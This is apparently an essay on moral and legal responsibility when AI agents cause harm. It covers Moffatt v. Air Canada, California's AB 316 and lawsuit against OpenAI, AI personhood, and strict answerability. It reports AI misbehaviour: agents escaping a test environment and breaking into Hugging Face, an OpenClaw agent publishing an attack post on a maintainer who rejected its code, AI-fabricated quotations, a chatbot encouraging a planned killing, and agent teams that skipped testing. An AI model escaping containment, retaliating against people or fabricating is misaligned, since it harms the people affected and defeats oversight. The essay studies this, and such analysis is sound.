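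Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. According to CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often retell the case as though Air Canada had declared its chatbot a legal person, but Rivers was describing what the airline's argument implied. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for the whole site.

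Moffatt v. Air Canada has limited reach because it doesn't bind other courts and rests on negligence. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the tribunal's findings included that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and made the false statement negligently. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. Under Moffatt, the letting company couldn't excuse itself by saying that the agent closed the account, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

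California has enacted a similar rule. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It was a precaution, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the law would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

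The California statute removes a defense but doesn't create a new ground for liability, so an injured person who sues for negligence still has to prove negligence. Baker Botts therefore slightly overstates the effect when it describes accountability as shifting to the people who built, modified or deployed the system. The statute does reduce the danger of "responsibility laundering", because a careless company can no longer escape liability by blaming its software.

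### Inferring fault from how a system works

Carelessness can be hard to prove when an AI agent has made hundreds of choices between a person's instruction and the harm. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say the request was lawful.

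One proposal is for courts to examine how an AI system operates and treat this as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the system's goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of the standard of care its makers applied. A causal map would then connect these features to the developer, the company that adapted the system, the company that deployed it and the user. The method is a legal fiction because it treats the system as if it had agency for the purposes of evidence while denying that it is a person.

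For the electricity agent, a court might ask whether anyone had rewarded it for closing as many accounts as possible. It might also ask whether the agent could predict what a power cut would do to a medical device, and whether its makers had prevented that prediction from affecting the decision to close the account. If the agent could easily have recognised the danger but nobody had told it to check, that would be good evidence of careless design.

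However, a general-purpose AI model may be able to predict harms that its makers never considered, so its ability to predict a harm is weak evidence that they foresaw it. The method would help courts find hidden fault, but Mukherjee and Chang also intend it to protect innocent defendants. In the original case, it ought to clear everybody because nobody was at fault.

Criminal law has a harder version of this problem, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen and was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The chatbot had encouraged him, and the judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail was plainly responsible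 for what he did, but no one was held responsible for the chatbot's encouragement.

Krook proposes new criminal offences. Users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards would be guilty on the basis of intent. Users and people hired by AI agents for tasks would also face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and developers would face it for harm to the public. The first offence targets people who deserve blame. Strict criminal liability is more troubling, because a conviction expresses condemnation, and without a requirement of fault it could condemn someone who had been careful. Limiting it to well-known risks makes this less likely, because people who run such risks are often careless.

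### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged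 cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press report, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesperson said that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the whole industry struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it also had good reason to expect trouble.

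If the allegations are true, the break-in left no responsibility gap, because the fault came earlier, as in the drunk driver's case. If OpenAI took all reasonable care and the attack was not foreseeable, the break-in would be closer to the electricity case. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on any of this.

A ruling might not settle the matter either, and a settlement might decide even less. The state is suing under two laws rather than for negligence. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The state could therefore win by showing that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading, without the court deciding who was to blame for the break-in.

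California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, repayment of money improperly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, such as by how many people the company misled. The court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

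Both named defendants are organisations, so a victory could establish that OpenAI was at fault without identifying who at the company was. By contrast, Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and pleads negligence and strict liability, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026).

### Making the AI a legal person

All these rules depend on there being a human or a company behind the AI system, and in future there might not be one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If that agent harmed someone, the victim would have nobody to sue.

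One proposal is to make some AI agents legal persons for limited purposes. Its proponents treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems, and argue that these can be granted separately. An agent could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote or being thought conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, mainly to protect it and to recognise its place in Māori life. In maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship, and a court can have it seized and sold if its owners don't appear. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

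Treating an ownerless agent like a ship that can be seized is reasonable if the agent has its own money. The comparison is weaker for agents without money. Seizing a ship works because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it, whereas anybody with a copy of an agent's software can restart it.

Giving legal personhood to an agent that has an owner could leave victims worse off. Suppose the letting company registers the electricity agent as a legal person with £500,000 and transfers all liability to it. A tenant with a £2 million claim would be £1.5 million short, and the company, which profited from the agent, would pay nothing more. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that let those who have profited from AI avoid liability for its harms. A law could require the agent to carry full insurance, but it could also require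 the letting company to carry it, and then the agent wouldn't need to be a legal person. Krook also considers holding AI agents responsible for crimes and finds this unsatisfying on practical grounds.

Leibo and colleagues reject any sharp division between legal and moral personhood, and include culpability among the things a community could assign to an AI without believing it conscious. If they are right, people could decide to make AI agents able to bear responsibility. They would ask whether distinguishing "real" blame from an officially assigned substitute makes any practical difference.

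A court could declare an AI agent culpable and take its money, but the tenant it harmed would still have nobody who understood the reproach or could be sorry. The declaration would also affect everyone else if it led people to stop asking what the software firm had done. Communities can decide whom to sanction, but it is much less clear that they can make a sanction amount to blame just by declaring it so.

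### Whether law can close the moral deficit

Hlynskyi claims that regulation doesn't close the deficit of responsibility. The claim holds for compensation without fault. The preamble to the European Union's directive justifies such liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, and that reason for making the software firm pay applies whether or not the firm deserves blame. When the law imposes fines without proof of fault, they also leave open whether anyone deserves blame, and they do little for the retribution gap if nobody deserved punishment.

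Law can change what people are to blame for. If a country has no rule about which side of the road to drive on, there is nothing wrong with choosing the left. Once the law requires everyone to drive on the right, a driver who keeps left and hits somebody is culpable. Similarly, suppose a new law requires companies to send the tenant a letter a week before any AI agent closes an electricity account. Before the law, reasonable people might disagree about whether the letters were necessary. Afterwards, a company that doesn't send them breaches a clear duty that exists to protect tenants, and an injured tenant can blame the company.

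If every company ignores the law, the agent injures four tenants a year, and each can say there was a 75% chance that a letter would have prevented the injury. All four could win in an ordinary civil court, where the standard of proof is "more likely than not", although one of them would probably have been injured anyway. If every company obeys, only one tenant a year is injured, and nobody is to blame. So a duty of care prevents some harms and turns others that looked like accidents into wrongs, but it leaves nobody responsible for harm that occurs despite full compliance.

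A stricter law might forbid companies from ever letting an AI agent wrongly close an account. Every wrongful closure would then break the law, even if no amount of care could have prevented it. But a careful company wouldn't be culpable just because it broke the law, and calling it culpable would only hide the gap in responsibility.

A law that reserved the job for human beings would go further and remove the structural deficit, so Hlynskyi's claim is too strong as a claim about all regulation. If the law covered every account, however, it would also lead to the extra injuries that clerks cause.

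A narrower law might avoid that drawback. If all the agent's grave errors fall on the 4,000 flats with medical devices, a law could bar AI agents from those accounts and let them handle the rest. Clerks would then cause about one grave injury in those flats every five years, compared with four a year under the agent, and the injured tenant could usually blame a clerk who should have read the note.

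## Answering for harm without being at fault

A sober, alert and well-trained lorry driver who is obeying every rule of the road runs over a child who has darted out in front of him. The philosopher Bernard Williams used this case to describe agent-regret, the sorrow of someone who wishes that their own action had not contributed to a terrible outcome. A passer-by may be just as sad about the death, but only the driver can wish that he hadn't killed the child. People would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and went back to work. Williams thought there was "something special about his relation to this happening" that his innocence does not remove (quoted in Goetze, *Mind the Gap*, 2022).

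The people behind the electricity agent also took reasonable care, so they are in a similar position to the driver. But agent-regret is a feeling, and the tenant needs to know whether anybody owes them anything.

### Strict moral answerability

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the driver does owe the child's family something. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Answering means giving their own reasons for what they did, which an eyewitness could not do. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. The driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and every driver has an obligation to avoid hitting people.

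The driver's answer can be short. He might say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. The family can expect to hear this from him even if the police have already told them everything. Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law because it requires the driver only to answer, and he can still avoid blame by showing that he took care.

The argument for this view begins with a claim that Kiener takes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do what you had a reason to do, even justifiably, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Suppose you had a reason to take your children to the beach today, but you had to look after a sick neighbour. You now have a reason to take them tomorrow or, if that's impossible, to make it up to them or at least apologise.

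The driver met his obligation to guard against hitting people, but he hit someone anyway. Kiener works out the next best thing the driver can do by asking what he must not do. If he told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, they would rightly find this callous, and his indifference would hurt them again. Answering their questions avoids this, and also recognises that they have a claim on him after an accident in which they suffered nearly all the harm. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, but says the argument isn't conclusive.

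The weakest step is applying Gardner's claim to the driver. The claim concerns reasons that people didn't comply with, but the driver complied fully with his obligation to take care. Kiener replies that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions didn't achieve the outcome they were for. A simpler repair is to say that the driver also had a reason not to run over the child, and didn't comply with that one. Since everybody has a reason not to harm others, this version would apply to anyone who causes harm, so it needs the obligation condition to narrow it down. A pedestrian who had stopped the driver a minute earlier to ask for directions also contributed to the death, but the parents could hardly demand an explanation from the pedestrian.

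### From nobody to hundreds of people

Kiener concludes that when AI systems cause harm, many people are usually responsible, rather than no one. The table shows how the two conditions apply to the electricity case.

| Party | Helped to cause the injury? | Had an obligation to guard against it? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting company | Yes, by letting the agent close accounts | Yes, as the company managing the tenants' accounts | Yes |
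| Property manager | Yes, by switching the agent on | Yes, by reviewing doubtful closures | Yes |
| Software firm | Yes, by building the agent | Yes, by testing it and deciding which closures a person sees | Yes |
| Model developer | Yes, by training the model | In general terms, by testing for weaknesses and publishing them | Probably |
| Electricity supplier | Yes, by cutting off the power | Probably, if it could have checked for medical devices first | Probably |
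| People whose writing the developer used to train the model | Very slightly | No | No |
| The AI agent | Yes | None that it could answer for | No |

The two conditions also separate the tenant's case from a power cut in a storm, which nobody would have caused.

The organisations in the table consist of people, many of whom meet both conditions. For a self-driving car, Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and users. These people don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not to be "cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, both are fully responsible for the death.

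In the electricity case, as in most AI accidents, each contribution was necessary for the harm but none was enough alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes each person more or less responsible than the assassins. Kiener thinks the disagreement matters little here, because a person either is answerable or isn't. A smaller contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, or mean that the victim should approach someone else first, but it doesn't remove the obligation. However, people are answerable only if they actually contributed to the harm. If a fault in the supplier's own software would have cut off the same flat an hour later, the programmers of that software would not have to answer for this injury.

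An abundance of answerable people creates a dilemma for victims. They can't in practice hold everyone answerable, and Kiener thinks picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Suppose 300 people at the developer, 40 at the software firm and six at the letting company are all answerable. If each of them spent ten minutes with the tenant, the tenant would spend nearly 58 hours hearing mostly the same thing.

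The second half of the dilemma is less serious than the first. If a victim may approach the most responsible people first, as Kiener allows, then choosing them isn't arbitrary. Having to explain yourself is also a much lighter burden than being punished, so it is less unfair to ask only some of the people involved. And if organisations can be responsible in their own right, as List argues, the tenant could get an answer from each of four or five organisations instead of 346 people. In practice, a more likely problem is that the tenant will ask the wrong person. The property manager is nearest, but whoever decided that the agent could close accounts without sending a letter first has much more to explain.

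### Parents, volunteers and users

When a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the other guests expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. Goetze attributes this to what he calls moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Parents have shaped their child, and developers have shaped their AI system by choosing the training data, deciding what to reward and judging when the training was finished, even if nobody wrote the system's rules. If the system harms someone, the developers should therefore take on some of a wrongdoer's duties, such as apologising, explaining what happened and correcting the system, even if they are not to blame.

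Goetze agrees with Matthias that the people who build AI systems are often too far from the harm, and too numerous, for ordinary judgements of responsibility to work. Kiener would make each of them answerable for their contribution, however small. Goetze instead derives their duties from the blurred boundary between their agency and the system's behaviour. Goetze's account fits the model developer, whose obligation to guard against wrongful closures is the vaguest in the table.

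But Goetze also holds that the more important a connection is to someone's identity, the stronger their reason to take responsibility. Suppose one engineer's work is central to her identity, while a colleague with the same job is just waiting to start law school. The tenant's claim on them shouldn't depend on how much the job means to each. Goetze could reply that their reason comes from their professional role, since computing professionals are often best placed to foresee and correct harm. That is a better reason, but it would hold whether or not anyone's agency was blurred.

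Other philosophers think that people can choose to become responsible. David Enoch argues that the lorry driver isn't responsible immediately after the accident but can, and should, take responsibility by an act of will. In earlier work, Kiener extended this idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that suitably placed people could become responsible for the harm these weapons cause just by declaring themselves responsible. Promises create obligations this way, but critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility for a past event where none existed.

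Strict answerability lets Kiener reply that the volunteer was answerable all along. By stepping forward, the volunteer gives the victim permission to hold them answerable, so nobody has to single them out. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) also draws on the rules by which states waive legal immunity. The comparison helps because a state that waives immunity lets a court hear a claim against it without creating that claim.

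*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that several volunteers share the work. In its main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI system, which classifies the tumour as benign, and the patient dies. The hospital and its staff would take responsibility for explaining the system's advice and making amends, and the developers for predicting and correcting its errors. In the electricity case, the letting company would talk to the tenant while the software firm and the developer worked on the fault.

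The paper classes this as "forced supererogation", a choice in which stepping forward is especially praiseworthy and failing to do so is wrong but not blameworthy. That leaves the tenant in a weak position if everyone stays silent. On Kiener's account, the tenant can demand an answer from the start and could blame anyone who refused. This is an advantage, because people who fear a lawsuit are unlikely to volunteer. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* replies to that fear by pointing out that a more accurate system should lead to fewer errors overall, though this might reassure a hospital's insurer more than a doctor who is about to apologise for an error.

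Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, want to give victims someone to blame. They argue that nobody has a right to act freely in society unless they can respect the same right in others and take the blame if they violate it. A machine can do neither, so it can act freely only on a right its user lends it. The user is therefore responsible before the machine acts. Here the user would be the letting company, which uses the agent for its own purposes.

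This is a good reason for the company to answer for the closure, but it doesn't show that a careful company deserves blame. To show that, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would have to treat the agent's failure to act on the note as the company's own carelessness, and even vicarious liability doesn't treat an employee's mistakes that way.

They also criticise rival proposals that assign responsibility to whoever knowingly takes the risk of using a machine. They say you aren't responsible for being mugged on holiday just because you knew that tourists sometimes get mugged. That is true, but you took a risk with your own safety, whereas the letting company exposed its tenants to one.

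Another view is that whoever benefits from an AI system should answer for it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke discuss a version from Champagne and Tonkens, in which a senior military commander accepts responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating, and point out that the owner of a self-driving car holds no such office. The benefit from civilian systems is usually money, which is a better reason to make someone pay for harm than to make them explain it. A pension fund with shares in the software firm profits from every sale but can't tell the tenant how the agent reads notes. Tenants benefit too, because the agent injures fewer of them than clerks would.

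### A judgement to answer for

Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't accept strict answerability as a form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. As Kiener explains Shoemaker's view, a harmful outcome reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change it. The lorry driver had no reason to hit the child and has nothing to change, so Shoemaker concludes he isn't answerable. Another of Kiener's papers, *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), responds to the related charge that the phrase is a contradiction in terms.

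Shoemaker's objection is less damaging in the electricity case. Few drivers weigh the risk to children before they set off, but the letting company considered the risk that the software would close the wrong account. It accepted that risk because clerks were worse, and it would probably accept it again. The tenant can ask the company to defend that judgement, because it concerned the same risk that led to the injury. The software firm also has a reason to re-examine what it did, because it will want the agent to take more notice of tenants' files. Even someone who agrees with Shoemaker could therefore hold both companies answerable for their decisions, though perhaps not for the injury itself. The property manager, who only switched the agent on as instructed, is more like the lorry driver.

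### Causes at a distance

A researcher who helped train the model two years earlier may feel that she doesn't have to answer for the tenant's injury, because the agent made the decision itself. This is often a good defence when a person made the decision. A shop that sells a kitchen knife doesn't normally have to answer for a stabbing, because the buyer chose to commit it. But the electricity agent can't take over responsibility as the buyer does, so its decision gives the researcher much less protection.

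Distance is a bigger problem for the obligation condition. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it. Those risks are obvious for a self-driving car, but a general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products. Overlooking a note in a file is a normal risk of training such a model, but cutting off a medical device hardly is. Whether the developer is answerable therefore depends on how specifically the harm is described, and the two conditions don't settle that.

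The causation condition is also less straightforward than it looks. *No Such Thing as Accident* argues that finding someone causally responsible for a harm already involves finding them morally responsible, even without fault in the traditional sense. If so, we can't identify the causes first and decide about responsibility afterwards, as people usually assume we can, and anyone who calls the developer a cause of the injury, but not the people whose writing the developer used, may be relying on a prior view about who should have been careful. This doesn't defeat Kiener's account, because the obligation condition makes that view explicit, but it does mean that tracing causes won't resolve a dispute over whether the developer should answer for the injury.

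### An apology from someone blameless

An apology usually admits a fault, so it isn't obvious what a blameless person can apologise for. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* suggests that the radiologist tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and that it was his job to protect the patient's health, and then say, "I am sorry to have failed in that charge." But the paper also considers his decision reasonable. The patient may hear a confession that the radiologist didn't intend, or suspect him of blaming the technology.

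Yet people do expect apologies for accidents. *Blameworthiness Without Culpability* examines what such expectations suggest about moral responsibility, and notes that accidents range from two people bumping into each other on a crowded pavement to events with much more serious consequences. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that people should find ways to respond to those who cause accidental harm without blaming them. It draws guidance from the law of civil wrongs and from restorative justice, in which the people affected by a harm meet to discuss how to repair it. Such a meeting could suit the tenant, who could ask questions and dispute the answers.

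The software firm's apology would still differ from the lorry driver's. The driver wishes above all that he hadn't been on that road, whereas the firm expects to injure four tenants a year and would rather carry on than let clerks injure twenty. If it is honest, it has to tell the tenant that it is sorry and would make the same choice again. A tenant who has seen the figures might accept this, but after a few years such apologies could easily sound routine.

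Nobody at the firm can say "I cut off your power" the way the driver can say "I hit your child." Kiener thinks everyone who contributed to an AI accident can fittingly feel agent-regret, however small their part. That may be so, but one of 300 engineers will probably feel little of it, and the tenant would be able to tell.

### Whether blame is still needed

Strict answerability, moral entanglement and voluntary responsibility all give the tenant someone who answers for the harm, and Goetze adds a forward-looking duty to correct the system. But neither this duty nor even a sincere and complete answer makes anyone culpable, so the culpability gap remains. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke do aim to restore blame, but they would need a further argument to show that a careful user deserves it.

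Kiener accepts that no one may be culpable but questions whether culpability is needed. If people reliably answered for the harm they helped to cause, victims would get recognition and respect, and companies would have a reason to take care. Kiener thinks anyone who still sees a gap should explain what blame would add. It might add little for the tenant if the person who answers can be hurt by the tenant's anger, as Vallor and Vierkant's clinician can, but a spokesperson who had only just heard of the tenant probably couldn't be.

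Kiener also allows blame if somebody's answers reveal a fault, and this may be the greatest practical benefit of strict answerability. A real tenant, unlike the one in the example, would have only the companies' word that they took reasonable care. If the tenant had to prove carelessness before anyone owed an explanation, a careless company could say nothing. Under strict answerability, the company has to explain itself first, and its explanation may expose a missing test or an ignored warning.

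## Requiring a named responsible person

If hundreds of people have to answer for the tenant's injury, each can expect someone else to do it. Hlynskyi's solution is to require that an identified person be responsible for whatever the agent does.

Hlynskyi calls this requirement the Principle of Responsibility Localization, or P5. It requires an identified "normative subject" to bear responsibility whenever an operational agent acts on others. A normative subject is a being that can decide consciously and have obligations, such as an adult human. If no such subject bears responsibility, the situation is illegitimate, apparently even if nobody gets hurt. The justification for P5 is a theorem, T1, according to which handing a task to an operational agent does not cut the link between the original decision and its loss-space, the range of irreversible losses to which the decision exposes other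 people.

Hlynskyi says that P5, T1 and the category of operational agent together yield a three-layer accountability scheme. The abstract does not describe the layers, but they may match the three components. In the electricity case, they would then be the agent that closed the account, a named person at one of the companies, and the link between that person's decision and the injury. Hlynskyi promises in the abstract both to close the deficit and to make the asymmetry "manageable", and the second would be much easier.

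### From an unbroken link to responsibility

The terms of the abstract suggest an argument like this:

1. Somebody consciously decided to put the agent to work, and that decision exposed the tenant to irreversible loss.
2. Only another person's conscious decision can break the link between such a decision and the loss.
3. The agent cannot decide consciously, and no other person decided to close this account.
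4. Therefore the link holds.
5. Anyone with an unbroken link to a loss is morally responsible for it.
6. Therefore whoever put the agent to work is morally responsible for the injury.

T1 stops at line 4. To support P5 with it, Hlynskyi needs something like line 5 as well.

Parents also start causal chains that end in their children's crimes, yet nobody holds a burglar's mother responsible for the burglary just because she gave birth to him. Line 2 explains why, since the burglar's own decision breaks the link between her and the crime. But suppose a three-year-old turns on a bath tap at night and floods the flat below, although his father has taken every sensible precaution. A child that young can't make the kind of decision that would break the link, so his father is still linked to the damage. The father ought to apologise and offer to pay for the ceiling, but he isn't to blame for the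 flood. The link gives him something to answer for without making him culpable, much as in Porter's account of delegation. If "responsible" in line 5 means culpable, line 5 is false.

Line 2 also has an awkward consequence. The developer decided to release the model, the software firm to build on it, the letting company to buy the agent, and the property manager to switch it on. If each decision breaks the link from the earlier ones, only the property manager keeps a link, despite having had the least say in how the agent worked. If later decisions don't break the link, both the burglar's mother and everyone in this chain keep theirs.

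Hlynskyi could reply that a decision breaks the link only if the person making it had enough knowledge and freedom to take over responsibility, and that the manager did not. That is sensible, but it makes responsibility depend mostly on knowledge and freedom rather than on the link.

### The last person to press start

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) comes close to accepting that responsibility falls on the last person who decides. Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory where a human operator presses a button to start each production cycle and robots do the rest. In a normal cycle, the operator is responsible for the finished car, because it would not exist if the operator hadn't pressed the button. In another cycle, the robots find that a part is missing, improvise a substitute from other parts and build a car that differs from the design. Calderonio hesitates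 to hold the operator fully responsible if that car hurts someone, since the operator could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. But on this view the robots didn't decide anything either, because they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt.

Calderonio thinks that pressing the button is "activation" rather than delegation. People who accept a delegated task take on responsibility for it, but not if somebody forces them to do it. A machine can't refuse the button, so pressing it transfers no responsibility. This also answers the comparison with parents. Children grow up and stop needing anyone to direct them, whereas an AI system needs someone to start it and give it a purpose, however capable it becomes. (Calderonio concedes that the comparison probably still works for programmers, as opposed to users.)

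That is a good reason not to think of machines as grown-up children, but it doesn't mean that the person who starts a machine controls what it does next. A car can't move until somebody starts it either, but a driver whose wheel comes off is still blameless if she had it checked. Calderonio's example is Sparrow's commander, who chose to launch the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. The commander had control over a risk, as in Himmelreich's reply to Sparrow, and whether he is to blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking. Calderonio writes at one point that the argument may narrow the responsibility gap "even if not entirely close it", which seems right.

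The factory example also makes it too easy to identify the responsible person. The factory has one operator, nobody else seems to make any choices, and the robots can't stop until they finish or fail. But the letting company can switch its agent off at any time. Someone there who noticed odd closures on Monday and left the agent running until Friday would be to blame for an injury on Thursday, no matter who had started it.

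### An agent with no known operator

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes rejecting an AI agent's code in February 2026. The agent had offered a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which Shambaugh helps maintain. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and the project had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Willison (2026) recounts that when Shambaugh closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

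The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) found that the agent had a human-seeming identity on the code-sharing site GitHub, the social network X and its own blog. OpenClaw's default settings encourage this with a message to the agent: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." For over a week nobody could find out who was running the agent, so it was the only visible party. It posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

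The operator then came forward, but anonymously. According to The Decoder, the operator called it a "social experiment", apologised, and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared.

If T1 is true, the operator had an unbroken link to the attack, but this didn't help Shambaugh, who didn't know whom to ask about it. P5 would have classified the situation as illegitimate, which wouldn't have helped him either. This was probably not a responsibility gap, since it looks careless to let an agent publish anything about real people without reading it first. Someone was probably to blame, but nobody could find them.

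Whether a person ordered the attack matters a great deal for blame, because ordering a defamatory post is worse than failing to supervise an agent that writes one. Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters, because either way one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without anyone tracing it, and he is right about the danger. The timing of the agent's GitHub activity may offer clues about whether someone ordered the attack, as Shambaugh suggested, but the operator knows the most about it and is hard to question while anonymous.

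The anonymous confession also shows that P5 needs to define more clearly what it means to identify someone. The responsible person had confessed and even apologised, but Shambaugh still couldn't have sued or met them. P5 helps only if the people an agent harms can find the person responsible for that agent. Hlynskyi may well agree, having argued elsewhere that concealing the link between a decision and its losses undermines legitimacy.

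Cars must be registered to an owner before they are driven, so the number plate can be used to trace the owner after a hit-and-run. P5 would work best in the same way, as a condition for running an agent at all. GitHub, for example, could require a human's name on file for every account that an agent uses, and disclose it after a credible complaint. Running an unregistered agent would then be a fault in its own right. Some people would ignore the rule, and because OpenClaw has no central off switch, nobody could stop all of their agents at once. But sites could refuse to deal with agents that weren't registered to a named person.

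The same affair included an AI error for which someone was clearly responsible. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Nobody had to work out which model had made the error or who had prompted it, because the article had a publisher with the power to withdraw it and a reputation to lose.

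### A name without authority

Companies can comply with a naming rule without giving the named person any power. Nguyen and colleagues call this "nominal responsibility". It is one of 20 conditions they found under which nobody can be held to account, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. It is also one of the least documented, supported by only three passages from the papers and three from the interviews. The study therefore shows that researchers and professionals have noticed the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is common.

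In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva imagines several teams who separately build parts of a medical AI tool. The licence requires them to name someone who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery picks one team to choose the person, and that team votes for its least popular member, who did little of the work. When the tool starts to misdiagnose patients, this person faces the moral and legal consequences. In another example, a shipping company makes a poorly paid middle manager responsible for every crash, although the job is mostly symbolic.

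Both people are identified and are normative subjects, so they would satisfy P5 as worded in the abstract. A rule like that could create many moral crumple zones.

The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, on autonomous drones, suggests how to avoid this. It argues that commanders can meaningfully be responsible only for judgements they really make. If the drone selects each target, the commander must be responsible for some other judgement, and somebody has to specify which. In the electricity case, no human judged this account, but the software firm's head of product decided which closures a person would see, and somebody at the letting company decided to buy the agent. Each could honestly sign for their own decision, but not for the closure itself.

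Signing has another advantage if the person is free to refuse. A head of product who has to sign before the agent is deployed gives some of the acceptance that the agent can't give, and can ask for more tests before signing. An employee who would lose their job for refusing gives much less of that acceptance.

A naming rule can also fail because the people it applies to don't know it exists. Nguyen and colleagues found many signs in the interviews, though not in the papers, that people who build or run AI systems don't know the accountability standards that already apply to them.

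### A safety lead among AI agents

Giving one party clear responsibility for safety can help even if that party can't be morally responsible. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

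The teams' software usually missed more sick patients than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software. With the two least capable models, the difference was about five points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave an emergency to other bystanders.

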